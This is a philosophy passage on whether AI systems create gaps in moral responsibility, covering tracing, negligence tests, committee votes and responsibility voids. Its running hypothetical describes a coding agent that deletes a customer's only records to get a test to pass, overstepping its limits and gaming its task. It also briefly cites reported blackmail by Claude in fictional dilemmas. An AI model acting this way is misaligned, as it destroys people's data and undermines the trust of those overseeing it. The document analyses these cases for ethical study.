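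The dilemma covers every case only because Robillard sets a high standard for agency. An agent in his sense can guide itself by moral reasons and can bear both responsibility and rights or interests. Everything else falls into a single category, so a dog is grouped with a hammer. That does not seem right. A four-year-old who pushes another child off a wall has chosen to do so, at least in the sense of picking an option in light of a goal, and the act is hers rather than her parents'. She is also too young to blame. If it makes sense to say that she chose but is not to blame, it makes sense to say the same about a machine. Robillard also remarks that responsibility is proportional to autonomy, which suggests that agency comes in degrees and fits badly with a choice between two options.

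Sparrow had already described this middle range, which lies between things that play only a causal part in an outcome and full moral agents. Entities in it have enough ends of their own that we can't simply attribute their actions to whoever set them going, but not enough moral capacity to be fully responsible. He puts child soldiers there and expects autonomous weapons to join them. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, allows for something similar. A robot that acts for its own reasons, in light of its own experience, would in effect be a moral agent, but certain incapacities might prevent it from being a responsible one.

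The comparison with children is inexact because Sparrow gives different reasons in the two cases. Children can suffer, and the reason we don't punish them as adults is that they do not fully understand what they have done. The aircraft in his story acts with full knowledge of the consequences, but he says it cannot be held responsible because it cannot suffer. Pettit's conditions for fitness to be held responsible require understanding and control but not the capacity to suffer, so someone who accepts them might conclude that the aircraft is to blame, if it can judge that killing prisoners is wrong. A machine with goals but no grasp of right and wrong, like a young child or a dog, would be a better example for Sparrow, because neither he nor Pettit would hold it responsible.

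### Whether the middle range produces a gap

Even if some machines belong in the middle range, it does not follow that they displace human responsibility. When a child soldier kills a civilian, most people blame the officer who armed the child, even though the child can make decisions. With the four-year-old, we decide whom to blame by asking how closely her parents were watching and whether she had pushed anyone before, not by working out exactly how much of an agent she is. We blame her parents if they were careless, but if they took ordinary care, we blame no one and usually call what happened a terrible accident, not a failure of our moral practices.

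Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, object to Himmelreich's third condition, asking why it should matter that an adult would have been responsible. They argue that if the machine is a minimal agent, we should compare it with other agents that lack moral agency, such as young children, and nobody thinks something is missing when we don't blame a young child. They call the comparison with adults "the anthropomorphic mistake".

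A defender of gaps could reply that the comparison is about the job, not the kind of thing that does it. Pilots used to decide whom to bomb, and when one of them murdered prisoners, there was someone to blame. An air force that replaces its pilots with autonomous weapons removes the people who could be blamed. Four-year-olds aren't given work that responsible adults used to do, except in armies that use child soldiers, which may be why Sparrow's comparison is so disturbing.

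The fact that a machine can replace a responsible person seems to be a better reason for comparing machines with adults, but it makes the machine's own choices less important. A landmine can do some of a sentry's work without choosing anything. Sparrow thinks that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. If replacing a responsible person is enough to mean that someone should be to blame for a harm, then a tool could leave a responsibility gap too. If it isn't enough, defenders of the argument need to explain why a machine's limited agency matters more than a child's or a dog's.

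### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, either no one deserves blame for the harm that a machine causes, or designers, manufacturers or regulators deserve it indirectly. They also argue that the concept of a gap contradicts itself, and their 2024 paper sets out this argument step by step. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but we cannot blame any human being. They assume that we cannot blame the machine either. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and if there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and there can be no gap.

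One could question the second step, because a man who has gambled away the money he owes still seems to have a reason to repay it, though he can't. But a better reply doesn't dispute that step. Da Silva cites a definition by Sebastian Köhler and colleagues on which it only has to *seem* fitting to hold someone to account. Blame can seem fitting without contradiction when there is nobody we can fairly blame, just as a straight stick can seem bent.

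This reply makes a gap a conflict between our intuitions and our theories, and the intuitions may be wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think they usually are, because people assume too quickly that someone must be to blame for a bad outcome and overlook excuses, justifications and the more distant people who were at fault. Da Silva responds by counting only intuitions that are robust and, plausibly, justified. Defenders of gaps can therefore keep a coherent concept, but they still have to show that some harms warrant more blame than anyone deserves. Veluwenkamp's later *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and revises it by dividing it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

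Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that the real problem is the "control gap". An agent has a control gap when its control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is only a minimal agent, should imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has a control gap because drink has impaired this ability so much that he puts others at an unacceptable risk. A careful, sober driver who hits someone because the sun is in her eyes does not have one, even if the accident is just as bad. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, since we forgive some human weaknesses that engineers could design out of a machine. The people who build, sell and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps, and they are to blame for neglecting this duty even if nobody has been hurt yet.

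This idea is useful because we can look for control gaps before anything goes wrong and without first deciding whether the machine makes choices. But it does not do everything people wanted the older concept to do. A machine with no control gap will still sometimes cause harm, and its victims will want to know what to think about it. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* starts from the victims' position and asks how people can make sense of such harms when nobody is justifiably responsible.

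### The dilemma and the deleted records

If the coding agent is a tool, its deletion of the customer's only records is much like a faulty clean-up script deleting them. The developer, the managers and the engineer are to blame to the extent that they should have foreseen it, and if none of them should have foreseen it, the deletion was an accident. If the agent is a full moral agent, it is to blame, because it had opened a file that described the records as the only copy and could have stopped to ask. Blaming it would do little for the customer, and the firm would also have to consider whether putting the agent to work wronged it.

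Suppose instead that the agent is in the middle range. Himmelreich's third condition is clearly met, because a human contractor who read that file and deleted the records anyway, just to pass a test, would be culpable. The first is met only if a language-model agent is at least a minimal agent. The second depends on the three human parties, and the agent's choices matter less to it than one might expect. The managers' main excuse is that they believed the database held made-up data, and that excuse is equally good whether an agent or a script deleted the records.

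The managers might say in their defense that they expected a system that can read "this is the only copy" to leave the records alone. It is reasonable to expect that of a contractor, though no one could expect it of a script. But the developer had warned buyers that the agent sometimes removes obstacles it ought to repair, so the managers had less reason to rely on its judgment than on a contractor's.

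Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would ask whether the agent had a control gap. It could delete the records but did not reliably treat a note that a copy was the only one as a reason to stop. They describe four ways to close such a gap, and most were available here. Making the agent a genuine moral agent may not be possible, but the developer could have trained it to imitate one better, or the firm could have had a person approve deletions. The firm could also have kept backups to make a deletion less harmful. A regulator could have barred such agents from any system that might hold customers' records.

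If the precautions the developer and the firm did take had already reduced the risk to an acceptable level, there was no control gap, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the loss a blameless accident. The customer might accept that explanation if a burst pipe had destroyed the records, but would find it much harder to accept after learning that the agent had opened the file a few minutes before the loss.

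## The reply that every machine choice traces back to people

Even if the agent chose to delete the records, people trained it, sold it, connected it to the database and gave it the task. People build every AI system and put it to work, so any harm it does would not have happened without human decisions. On this view, anyone who reports a responsibility gap has stopped looking for the responsible people too soon.

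Many who argue this way treat software as a tool. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) describes their position as the view that an algorithm's behaviour, however complex the algorithm, is a collection of its designers' and users' decisions. But the reply doesn't depend on that claim. A critic of responsibility gaps can grant that the agent made a choice and still blame the people who put it in a position to make one, just as we can blame an officer for encouraging a soldier who chose to murder a prisoner.

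### Who decides that there will be a gap

Matthias argued that society will not give up learning machines, so the gap will remain. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, thinks this misunderstands how technology develops. In her view, Matthias and Sparrow write as if each technical advance led automatically to the next, until nobody understands the machines. Research on the history of technology suggests that engineers, funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public want different things, and the result depends on who prevails. She cites a US Defense Department report from 2012 that put less weight on autonomous robots and more on robots that support human decisions. Uncontrollable machines will come into use only if people build, release and accept them.

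Johnson then argues that people can decide to use a machine that nobody can control without also deciding to accept that nobody is responsible for what it does. She sees responsibility as part of a relationship in which one party owes another an account of its conduct, on terms set by laws, professional codes and shared expectations. Licensed engineers, for example, are legally liable for the designs they sign off. Society could make similar arrangements for AI agents, so whether a gap ever arises "depends on human choices not technological complexity".

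This is a good argument against thinking that gaps are inevitable, but it does not rule out a gap in culpability. Johnson allows that a gap may occur, and insists only that people will have brought it about. The duties she describes are mostly forms of answerability and liability, which people can create by agreement, but they can't create culpability that way. If a town resolved that its mayor was to blame for every flood, the mayor might have to explain each flood and even pay for it, but would not be guilty of causing it. Johnson's main reason for keeping people responsible is that it presses developers to make their products safe. That benefit can justify penalizing someone, but it can't make it fair to blame them.

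### Pressing the start button

A more radical version of the reply holds that only people can be responsible because machines never really act. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a car factory that runs by itself once someone presses a button. Normally the robots build the car as designed, and whoever pressed the button is responsible for it. One day a part is missing. Instead of stopping, the robots make a substitute from other parts, and the finished car differs from the blueprint. Nobody foresaw this, so it seems unfair to hold the person who pressed the button responsible for the changes. Calderonio answers that the robots did not decide anything. They carried out a program that already provided for adapting to problems and would not have run unless someone started it.

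People respond to triggers too, but Calderonio thinks triggers do not bind them. Someone whose alarm goes off can stay in bed, whereas the factory can only finish the car or fail. Adding code that made the system refuse some instructions at random would make no difference, because the refusals would express the will of the programmer who added it. Calderonio applies this to the commander in Sparrow's argument, who could have left the weapon switched off and knew that an autonomous weapon might make mistakes. Her will was the last human will that contributed to the death, so she is responsible for it.

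The fact that something has to be started by someone else is weak evidence that it cannot choose. A patient whose heart has stopped will never do anything again unless a doctor restarts it, yet he is responsible for what he does after leaving hospital. Calderonio could reply that the patient needs starting only once, while an AI system needs an input for every operation. But that input doesn't have to come from a person. An agent may begin work because a test has failed or another agent has sent it a message, and the last human decision may have been months earlier. Calderonio concedes that responsibility for such distant results does not fit easily into the usual categories of intent, fault and causation.

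His point about foreseeable mistakes is more important, because it would apply even if machines could choose. But knowing that something might go wrong is not enough to make a person responsible for it. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, point out that a careful traveller who knows she might be mugged on holiday is not responsible if it happens. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, gives an example in which someone else is hurt. A person who organises a cricket match is not morally responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. Both the traveller and the organiser knew the risk and could have avoided it.

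### Causal tracing and culpability tracing

Since the last human act before a harm may be innocent, the reply needs a way to pick out the acts that deserve blame. Philosophers already have one for people who do harm when they can't control themselves. A very drunk driver may lack both the control and the knowledge that responsibility usually requires. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian on the way home. He could not have avoided the pedestrian by then, but he could have stayed sober, and everyone knows, or should know, that alcohol impairs driving. So we trace his responsibility back to the drinking.

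Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, contrasts two drivers who crash, one because he is drunk and the other because his new medicine has a side effect he doesn't know about. Causal tracing follows an outcome back to the human acts that contributed to it. It succeeds for both drivers, since each freely took the drink or pill that led to his crash. Culpability tracing looks for an earlier act that was itself blameworthy with respect to the outcome, and it succeeds only for the drunk driver.

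Culpability tracing works only if the person controlled the earlier act and the outcome was foreseeable enough at the time. The act must also have been wrong, at least partly because it risked that kind of outcome. This last requirement is easy to overlook because drunk drivers so obviously meet it. Suppose a surgeon performs a necessary operation that she knows kills one patient in a thousand. She fully controls whether to operate and foresees that the patient might die, but she is not to blame for the death if the patient consented and she did her job well.

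Dan, the drunk driver, also differs from an AI developer in that his responsibility for what he did drunk goes back to what he did sober. With AI, we trace what a machine did back to what a person did, and if the machine made a choice, we have to pass from one agent to another. Porter explains how this could work by treating the use of an autonomous system as delegation. On this account, someone who hands over a decision to a machine authorises it to act in her place, so what it does is attributable to her as if she had done it herself, even if she could not have foreseen it.

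Porter means by this only that the person is open to moral appraisal. Whether she is also blameworthy depends on whether she was negligent and whether her purpose justified the risk to others. In one of Porter's examples, a care home uses robots that help residents out of their chairs and adapt to their preferences. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot wrench his shoulders and wrists. On Porter's account, we can attribute Tom's injury to the people who developed, approved and deployed the robot. But if they took proper care and the robots' help justifies the risk, none of them is blameworthy.

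In the coding case, tracing the causes leads easily to the developer, the managers and the engineer. It also leads to whoever carried out the migration two years earlier and left one customer's real records in a test database. If that was careless, this person may be more culpable than anyone who dealt with the agent, and we would have missed them if we had asked only who could control the agent. So critics of responsibility gaps are right that we should look further back before concluding that nobody is to blame.

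### How much has to be foreseeable

The further back we trace a choice, the less people could have foreseen its results. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that this is a problem even when no machine is involved. In his example of Jeff the Jerk, a fifteen-year-old decides to become more of a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular with girls. He succeeds, becomes insensitive to other people's feelings, and in middle age is rude and callous to employees as he lays them off. Even if he can't help it by then, he still seems to be to blame, but at fifteen he could not have foreseen those layoffs. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine our idea of what a responsible person has to know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

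Fischer and Tognazzini reply that whether the outcome was foreseeable depends on how we describe it. The young Jeff could not have foreseen laying off these employees, or any employees. But he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and they think this is enough. They say something similar about Vargas's case of a man who throws his niece in the air after a few beers and fails to catch her. He could not have known that he would drop her this time, but he knew that he might. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe (2011) also argues that tracing is much less problematic once we look more closely at what the knowledge condition involves.

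Shabo thinks this answer works for Jeff only because Jeff decided to become a certain kind of person. He imagines a boy called Greg who picks up a sneering manner from his popular classmates without ever deciding to. Greg later drops the manner but doesn't notice that he has become unable to take seriously the interests of people he considers beneath him. Years later, hoping for a slightly larger bonus, he recommends far more job cuts than his superiors expect. Shabo goes through twelve points in Greg's life and finds none at which Greg should have foreseen this. Shabo suggests that we might keep the foreseeability requirement for cases like drunk driving and drop it for cases where someone's character forms gradually through free acts.

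The developer in the coding case is more like Jeff. It knew that its agent sometimes removed obstacles, so it could foresee that the agent would one day delete something important, though not what or whose. Other developers may be more like Greg. Kutasov and colleagues attributed Claude's blackmail in fictional dilemmas largely to safety training with hardly any examples of tool use, and it is hard to say when anyone should have expected that result. Shabo's compromise does not obviously cover such cases. We are inclined to blame Greg because his callousness grew out of how he treated people, but a gap in a training dataset need not reflect badly on anyone.

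Describing the outcome broadly also makes foreseeability too weak a test. Everyone who sells ladders can foresee that someone will get hurt somehow, so foreseeing that much does not separate the guilty from the innocent. Guilt then depends entirely on whether it was wrong to take the risk.

### Ten harms in a million tasks

American lawyers have a rough test for this, named after the judge Learned Hand, who proposed it in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under it, a person is negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

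Suppose that a developer's agent performs one million tasks a year and causes a serious harm in one out of every 100,000. That makes ten harms a year. If each costs $200,000, the expected loss is $2 million. The developer considers two precautions:

- An automatic check on deletions would cost $500,000 a year and halve the rate of harm. It would prevent five harms, which would have cost $1 million, so the developer is negligent if it omits this check.
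- A further check, in which people review the agent's work, would cost $3 million a year and prevent the last five harms. These would also have cost $1 million, so the developer is not negligent if it omits this one.

The developer can also choose not to run the agent. With the first check in place, each task costs 50 cents in checking and a dollar in expected harm. By Hand's test, the developer may run the agent only if the average task is worth more than $1.50 to people after all other costs.

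If the developer omits the first check, culpability tracing leads from the year's ten harms back to that omission, but five of them would have happened anyway, and there may be no way to tell which. Every victim can say that the developer negligently doubled the risk, but perhaps none can show that the negligence caused her own loss. If the developer installs the first check and omits the second, about five harms a year will still occur. Each traces causally to the people who built, sold and used the agent, none of whom was negligent.

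One can object that Hand's test is too lenient as a moral standard. It adds up costs regardless of who bears them, so it allows a developer to save $3 million by leaving other people with $1 million in losses. Porter's standard is stricter because the purpose of using the machine must justify the risk to others. The developer could partly meet the objection by compensating the five victims, which would still cost less than the second check.

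### Whether the last five harms leave a gap

Those who argue that responsibility gaps exist can say they had exactly these five harms in mind. List, following Himmelreich's definition, allows for a gap even when a system's developers, owners, operators and regulators were all diligent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the five harms accidents, provided the remaining risk was acceptable. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, also denies that AI creates a gap in culpability, but accepts that it creates gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

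Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that a low error rate cannot turn a wrong into an accident. If an employee makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues and then does something morally wrong, her good record does not excuse it. They are right about the employee, but she is someone we can blame. She remains guilty, though her record may excuse the employer who trusted her. The comparison is a reason not to call the five harms accidents only if the agent did something similar to what she did.

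The five harms may differ in this respect. Suppose that in three of them, the agent misread a damaged file that a careful person would probably have misread too. We would not blame a person for that, so these three are accidents on any view. In the other two, the agent read a note saying that some records were the only copy and deleted them anyway to finish its task. A person who did that would be to blame. If the agent is only a complicated mechanism, these two losses are still much like the damage from a burst pipe. If it chose to delete the records in light of its goals, the customers have more reason to think that something wronged them, though one could say the same of a four-year-old who pushes another child off a wall. Tracing the two deletions back to people can establish how much blame those people deserve, but not whether the deletions call for more blame than that.

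### Designers, parents and three human roles

A critic might insist that the two deletions are the developer's doing, since the developer gave the agent whatever goals it had. List replies that designers cause an AI system's attitudes but do not constitute them. What a company believes and wants, by contrast, depends on what its members think and do under its rules, so the company cannot change its mind unless something changes among the members. An AI system's attitudes depend on people only as an effect depends on its causes. A system that learns can acquire new attitudes without its designers doing anything further, and it would carry on as before if they all changed their minds. So the designers' influence on the system is not enough to make its actions theirs. Manipulation arguments in the debate about free will raise the further question of whether such influence would stop a choice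 from being the agent's own.

List compares designers to parents. Parents do a great deal to make their child the person she is, but as an adult she is a separate agent, and we don't normally hold them responsible for what she does. List does not think this lets everyone off. People can still be responsible for what an AI system does if they played one of three roles:

- Someone plays an enacting role by operating the system knowingly, willingly and without coercion.
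- Someone plays an authorising role as an owner, provider or regulator.
- Someone plays a design role as a creator, manufacturer, software designer or policy maker.

In the coding case, the engineer had an enacting role, the managers an authorising role and the developer a design role. Each role brings a duty to take care beforehand, and possibly further duties after something goes wrong. We can use the roles to identify whose conduct to examine, but we still need culpability tracing to find out whether any of these people was at fault. List adds that even their combined responsibility may be less than a human would have had for the same act.

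The comparison with parents supports List's point that someone can help make an agent without being the author of everything it does, but it is weak in other ways. Calderonio objects that children grow out of their dependence on their parents, while an AI system always depends on people for its inputs. He accepts that the comparison probably fits programmers but thinks it fails for users, because the system never leaves their care.

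The comparison with parents doesn't fit programmers very well either. A developer can train many versions of a model and keep the best one, test it in advance on many of the situations it might face, and withdraw it if it turns out badly. Parents can't do any of this with a child. Because a developer releases many copies of the same model, it can also measure how often they go wrong. If it knows that its agent causes ten harms in a million tasks, it can apply Hand's test quickly, whereas nobody could sensibly apply that test to bringing up a child.

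A more serious problem is that List's comparison is with adult children. Parents can step back when their daughter grows up partly because she can now take the blame herself. If the developer steps back from an agent that is not fit to be held responsible, there may be nobody left to blame. The developer's position is closer to that of a four-year-old's parents, who have to watch her more closely the more likely she is to hurt someone. List's own proposal for regulation reflects this concern by allowing autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on full responsibility for them.

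## The problem of many hands

The problem of many hands arises when many people contribute to a harm and no one's share warrants the blame the harm seems to call for. It can arise even when people make every decision and no machine chooses anything. Suppose an ordinary clean-up script had deleted the customer's records. Whoever carried out the migration, the managers who never looked inside the test database and the engineer who ran the script without checking it would each have been slightly careless, but it would seem harsh to blame any of them for destroying a customer's only records.

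The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual responses are to blame whoever is in charge or the whole group, but Thompson thought both distort what responsibility means. He thought officials could still be held personally responsible. He would judge each one by what they caused and willingly did, and examine their excuses closely.

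In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) explains her account and updates it for machine learning. Nissenbaum found many hands at four levels. Often nobody at a software company is responsible for all the decisions about a product. Different groups of engineers write different parts of it, often using other people's code. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. And if it controls a physical machine, investigators may struggle to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them failed. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac 25* discusses her barriers in connection with a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

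Choices made by machines play no role in Nissenbaum's account. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a fatal shooting. The bullet plays an active part in the death but has no intentions. She thought that people who blame the computer tend to overlook the people who are responsible.

Machine learning increases the number of people involved. Some choose the data, while others define the task, train the model or watch how it behaves after release. A small company may also build its product on another company's trained model, which many people helped to make.

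### The sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*

Pettit's best-known example of a shortfall is a shipping disaster that involved no computers. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep, the officer who should have made sure they were closed had gone to the bridge, and the captain had no warning light for the doors. The ship capsized and 193 people died. According to *Two Other Stories*, legal proceedings against the company and individual directors collapsed, which helped lead to a new corporate manslaughter law in 2007.

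In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) quotes a legal commentator who thought the courts could give no weight to the company's sloppiness because they first had to find an individual who was liable. As a result, List says, the disaster was in effect treated as bad luck.

Small lapses by several people can together produce a disaster. Suppose ten people each carry out a check that catches a dangerous fault half the time. If all ten do their jobs, one fault in 1,024 gets through. Someone who skips her check, expecting the other nine to do theirs, raises this to one in 512, adding a risk of about one in a thousand. If all ten skip their checks for the same reason, the risks they each expected to add total only about 1%, but every fault gets through and the harm is certain.

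This depends on each of them reasonably trusting the others. Someone who knows that her colleagues skip their checks also knows that hers may be the only one left, so skipping it is much worse. If everybody at the ferry company knew how sloppy it was, more of them may have been seriously to blame than the courts could establish.

The ferry is therefore a disputed example. Da Silva reports that the philosopher Lars Moen thinks it untypical, because the standard cases involve a group with a clear structure for making decisions. Moen prefers another of Pettit's examples, in which a three-person committee at an employee-owned firm has to decide whether to cut pay to fund a safety measure. Because three people are hardly "many", Da Silva cites such committees as evidence that responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands may not be quite the same.

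### Three members with three doubts

The same structure can arise when a company releases a product. In another invented case, a company makes a simple program that hospitals use to look up drug doses. A release board of three has to decide whether the data behind the doses, the tests of the program and the plans for monitoring errors are adequate. The members settle each question by majority vote, and the rule is to release the program if and only if the answer to all three is yes. Each member has a different doubt:

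| | Data adequate? | Tests adequate? | Monitoring adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mark | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result under the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

Every question passes by two votes to one, so the board releases the program, although all three members would have voted against the release if asked directly. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. Changing the voting rule does not remove the difficulty. List explains that a group that decides several connected questions by majority vote will sometimes contradict itself, so it must sometimes depart from what most of its members think to keep its judgments consistent.

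Suppose the data contain an error and a patient dies of an overdose. Ines, Mark and Ruth can each show that they thought releasing the program was a mistake. If people are to blame for a group's decision only when they supported it, nobody is to blame for the release.

The dilemma rules out blaming the members for supporting the release, but they can still be blamed in other ways. Mark and Ruth voted that the data were adequate, and if they hadn't read the data properly, they are culpable for the overdose even though they had other objections to releasing the program. All three may also be to blame for not speaking up after the vote and asking to reconsider, if they could see that the rule had produced a decision none of them wanted.

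It also does not follow that the death calls for more blame than anyone deserves. If Ines's doubt was far-fetched and the other two had excellent reasons to trust the data, the board was right to reject her objection, and the death might be an accident.

The case leaves a gap only if the decision was bad even though every vote was reasonable, which is possible. A manager deciding alone would have been reckless to go ahead after hearing one competent colleague doubt the data, another the tests and a third the monitoring. The board heard the same three warnings, but its members outvoted each one separately. No one did anything as bad as the manager would have done, though the result was the same.

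### Responsibility voids

Some work in logic and computer science uses a stricter notion, the responsibility void. A void exists when a bad outcome occurs and no one had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. To put this formally, let H(a, b) mean that the harm occurs if one person does a and everyone else, taken together, does b. That person is "counterfactually responsible" if the harm occurred and

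∃a ∀b ¬H(a, b),

which means that she had some option a that would have prevented the harm regardless of b. There is a void if the harm occurred and this is true of nobody.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates the idea with a salsa competition. Every team must send a woman and a man in matching colours to the opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles choose their costumes without consulting one another and turn up in red, white and blue, so the organisers disqualify them. None of them could have chosen a colour that guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility void.

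The void disappears if they choose in turn and can see the earlier choices. If Ann goes first, Bob and Charles could each match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If she goes last, she can match either man, so she alone is responsible if she doesn't. Jiang and Naumov call having more than one responsible person "diffusion" and count it as a defect too, because each person can blame the others.

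Having people decide one after another does not always prevent a responsibility void. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose both refuse and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. The board could not have saved him by itself, and once it had refused, neither could the governor. So there is a void whichever decides first. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge that a different definition of responsibility would make both responsible, since each refusal guaranteed the execution.

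The release board has a void if its members vote simultaneously. Even if Ines voted no on everything, the program would be released if the other two voted yes on everything. Now suppose they vote in turn, in the order of the table. Once Ines has voted no on the data, Mark can stop the release by doing the same. Ruth can stop it too, by adding a second no on either the data or the tests. There is no longer a void, but Mark and Ruth could each have prevented the release only by voting against something they honestly thought adequate. It would be odd to say that voting in turn had made them more culpable.

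The counterfactual definition of responsibility can also make an innocent person responsible. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, but the uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on. By this definition he alone was responsible, though he was only trying to obey the law.

The opposite mistake is also possible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of two factories, each with 20 kg of a pollutant, beside a river where 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If both dump their waste at the same time, neither could have saved the fish by holding back, so there is a responsibility void even though both factories seem plainly at fault.

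Under a better test that List describes, an act contributed to an outcome if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Either factory's waste passes this test, because it was enough to kill the fish by itself. So does a vote in a five-to-nothing decision, even though changing one vote would have made no difference. But the test establishes only causation, not whether the contributor was at fault. A void is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a shortfall in culpability.

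### Designing a procedure without voids

Voids are still useful to people who design procedures, because they show that a procedure never put anyone in a position to prevent the harm. The easiest remedy is to let one person decide everything. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved that this is the only remedy in committees with a discursive dilemma, if the designers also want to avoid what they call fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different aspects of the result. Jiang and Naumov explain that Braham and van Hees used a looser test than the one above. They asked whether someone had failed to take the most effective action to prevent the outcome, since hardly anyone on such a committee can guarantee an outcome.

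Fragmentation does not seem to be a serious problem for the release board. If the data caused the death, we can ask Mark and Ruth why they approved the data. If the tests should have caught the error, Ines and Ruth have to explain why they approved the tests. The board could accept this division of blame and remain a committee.

Jiang and Naumov consider procedures in which everyone acts once, in a fixed order, and find many without a dictator that avoid both voids and diffusion. They also show that recognising such a procedure can be hard. When a logical formula describes the procedure, checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of the form "for every x, is there a y such that…?" in which x and y are lists of true-or-false values. Checking for voids is Π₃-complete, which adds another "for every" and is probably harder. Surprisingly, checking for both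 at once is only as hard as checking for diffusion.

Under standard assumptions about computation, no program can carry out these checks quickly for every large procedure. This matters less for small committees. Three members voting yes or no on three questions can vote in only 512 ways, which a computer can check instantly. But someone designing a process with hundreds of participants may have no practical way to be certain that it contains no void.

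In their second paper, Jiang and Naumov ask who is responsible for the void itself. Suppose one of the two factories acts before the other, and both dump their waste. The first factory could not have guaranteed that the fish survived. But if it had held back, the second factory could have guaranteed their survival and would have been responsible for any deaths. The first factory is therefore "second-order" responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the deaths. If nobody is second-order responsible either, one can look for someone who is third-order responsible, and so on.

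Jiang and Naumov prove that this search always ends. If n people each act once, in turn, and the harm was avoidable, then someone is responsible at some order no higher than n. The number of orders needed varies, and checking whether the first d orders are enough is Π_{2d+1}-complete, so each extra order makes the check harder.

The factory's second-order responsibility is a strange kind of fault, because people would blame the factory for poisoning the river, not for depriving its neighbour of the chance to be blamed. The idea is more convincing in another of their examples. A reviewer who fails to review an assigned conference paper is responsible for that failure. If the chair never assigned the paper to anyone, no reviewer is responsible, and the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is. This seems to be a real fault, because the chair's job is to make sure that someone has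 the task.

### What complete records would leave open

Suppose the company recorded everything the release board did, including who voted for what and why. Causal tracing would then fully succeed and lead to all three members, because each could have stopped the release by changing one particular yes to a no, given how the others voted. Culpability tracing requires a blameworthy vote, and it may lead to no one if each vote was a reasonable judgment on the evidence. An investigator could therefore know everything about the decision and still not find enough blame for it.

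This limits the reply that every harm traces back to people. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which updates Nissenbaum's work, treats tracing harms through layers of borrowed models as a technical problem that people can solve. That may well be right, and solving it would help many victims. But Nissenbaum listed "bugs" as a separate barrier, because developers describe errors as inevitable in software and so avoid admitting fault. The update adds that this excuse is more plausible for machine learning, where some errors come from the statistical nature of the method. Better records can show who introduced an error, but not whether it was wrong to accept the risk of it.

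### Missing evidence and fixed totals

A critic can reply that individuals usually are responsible and we only lack the evidence to show it. Lauwaert and Oimann make a similar point about the ferry. Investigators may also choose not to look for that evidence. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 stated that it did not aim to assign individual blame, and one of its chairs later explained that naming people would have torn the commission apart. Thompson argues in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that the commission could have guided later officials better by saying who had failed and how. Someone who read only its report might conclude that nobody was seriously at fault, even though the commission had not tried to find out.

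Thompson also thinks that organisations accept weak excuses. An official may say that if she hadn't done something, a colleague would have. But if that excused her, it would also excuse the colleague, and so everyone. An oil executive may say that he could not have foreseen one drilling team's particular mistake. Thompson replies, much as Fischer and Tognazzini did about Jeff, that the executive should have expected mistakes of that kind if, for example, the company rewarded people for finishing quickly.

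Thompson defends individual responsibility but does not think it always accounts for all of the harm. He writes that even after we reject the bad excuses and blame everyone as far as we fairly can, the harm from a large oil spill or a financial crisis exceeds the sum of what individuals did. Better evidence and stricter standards would therefore remove some apparent gaps, but in his view they would often leave some harm unaccounted for.

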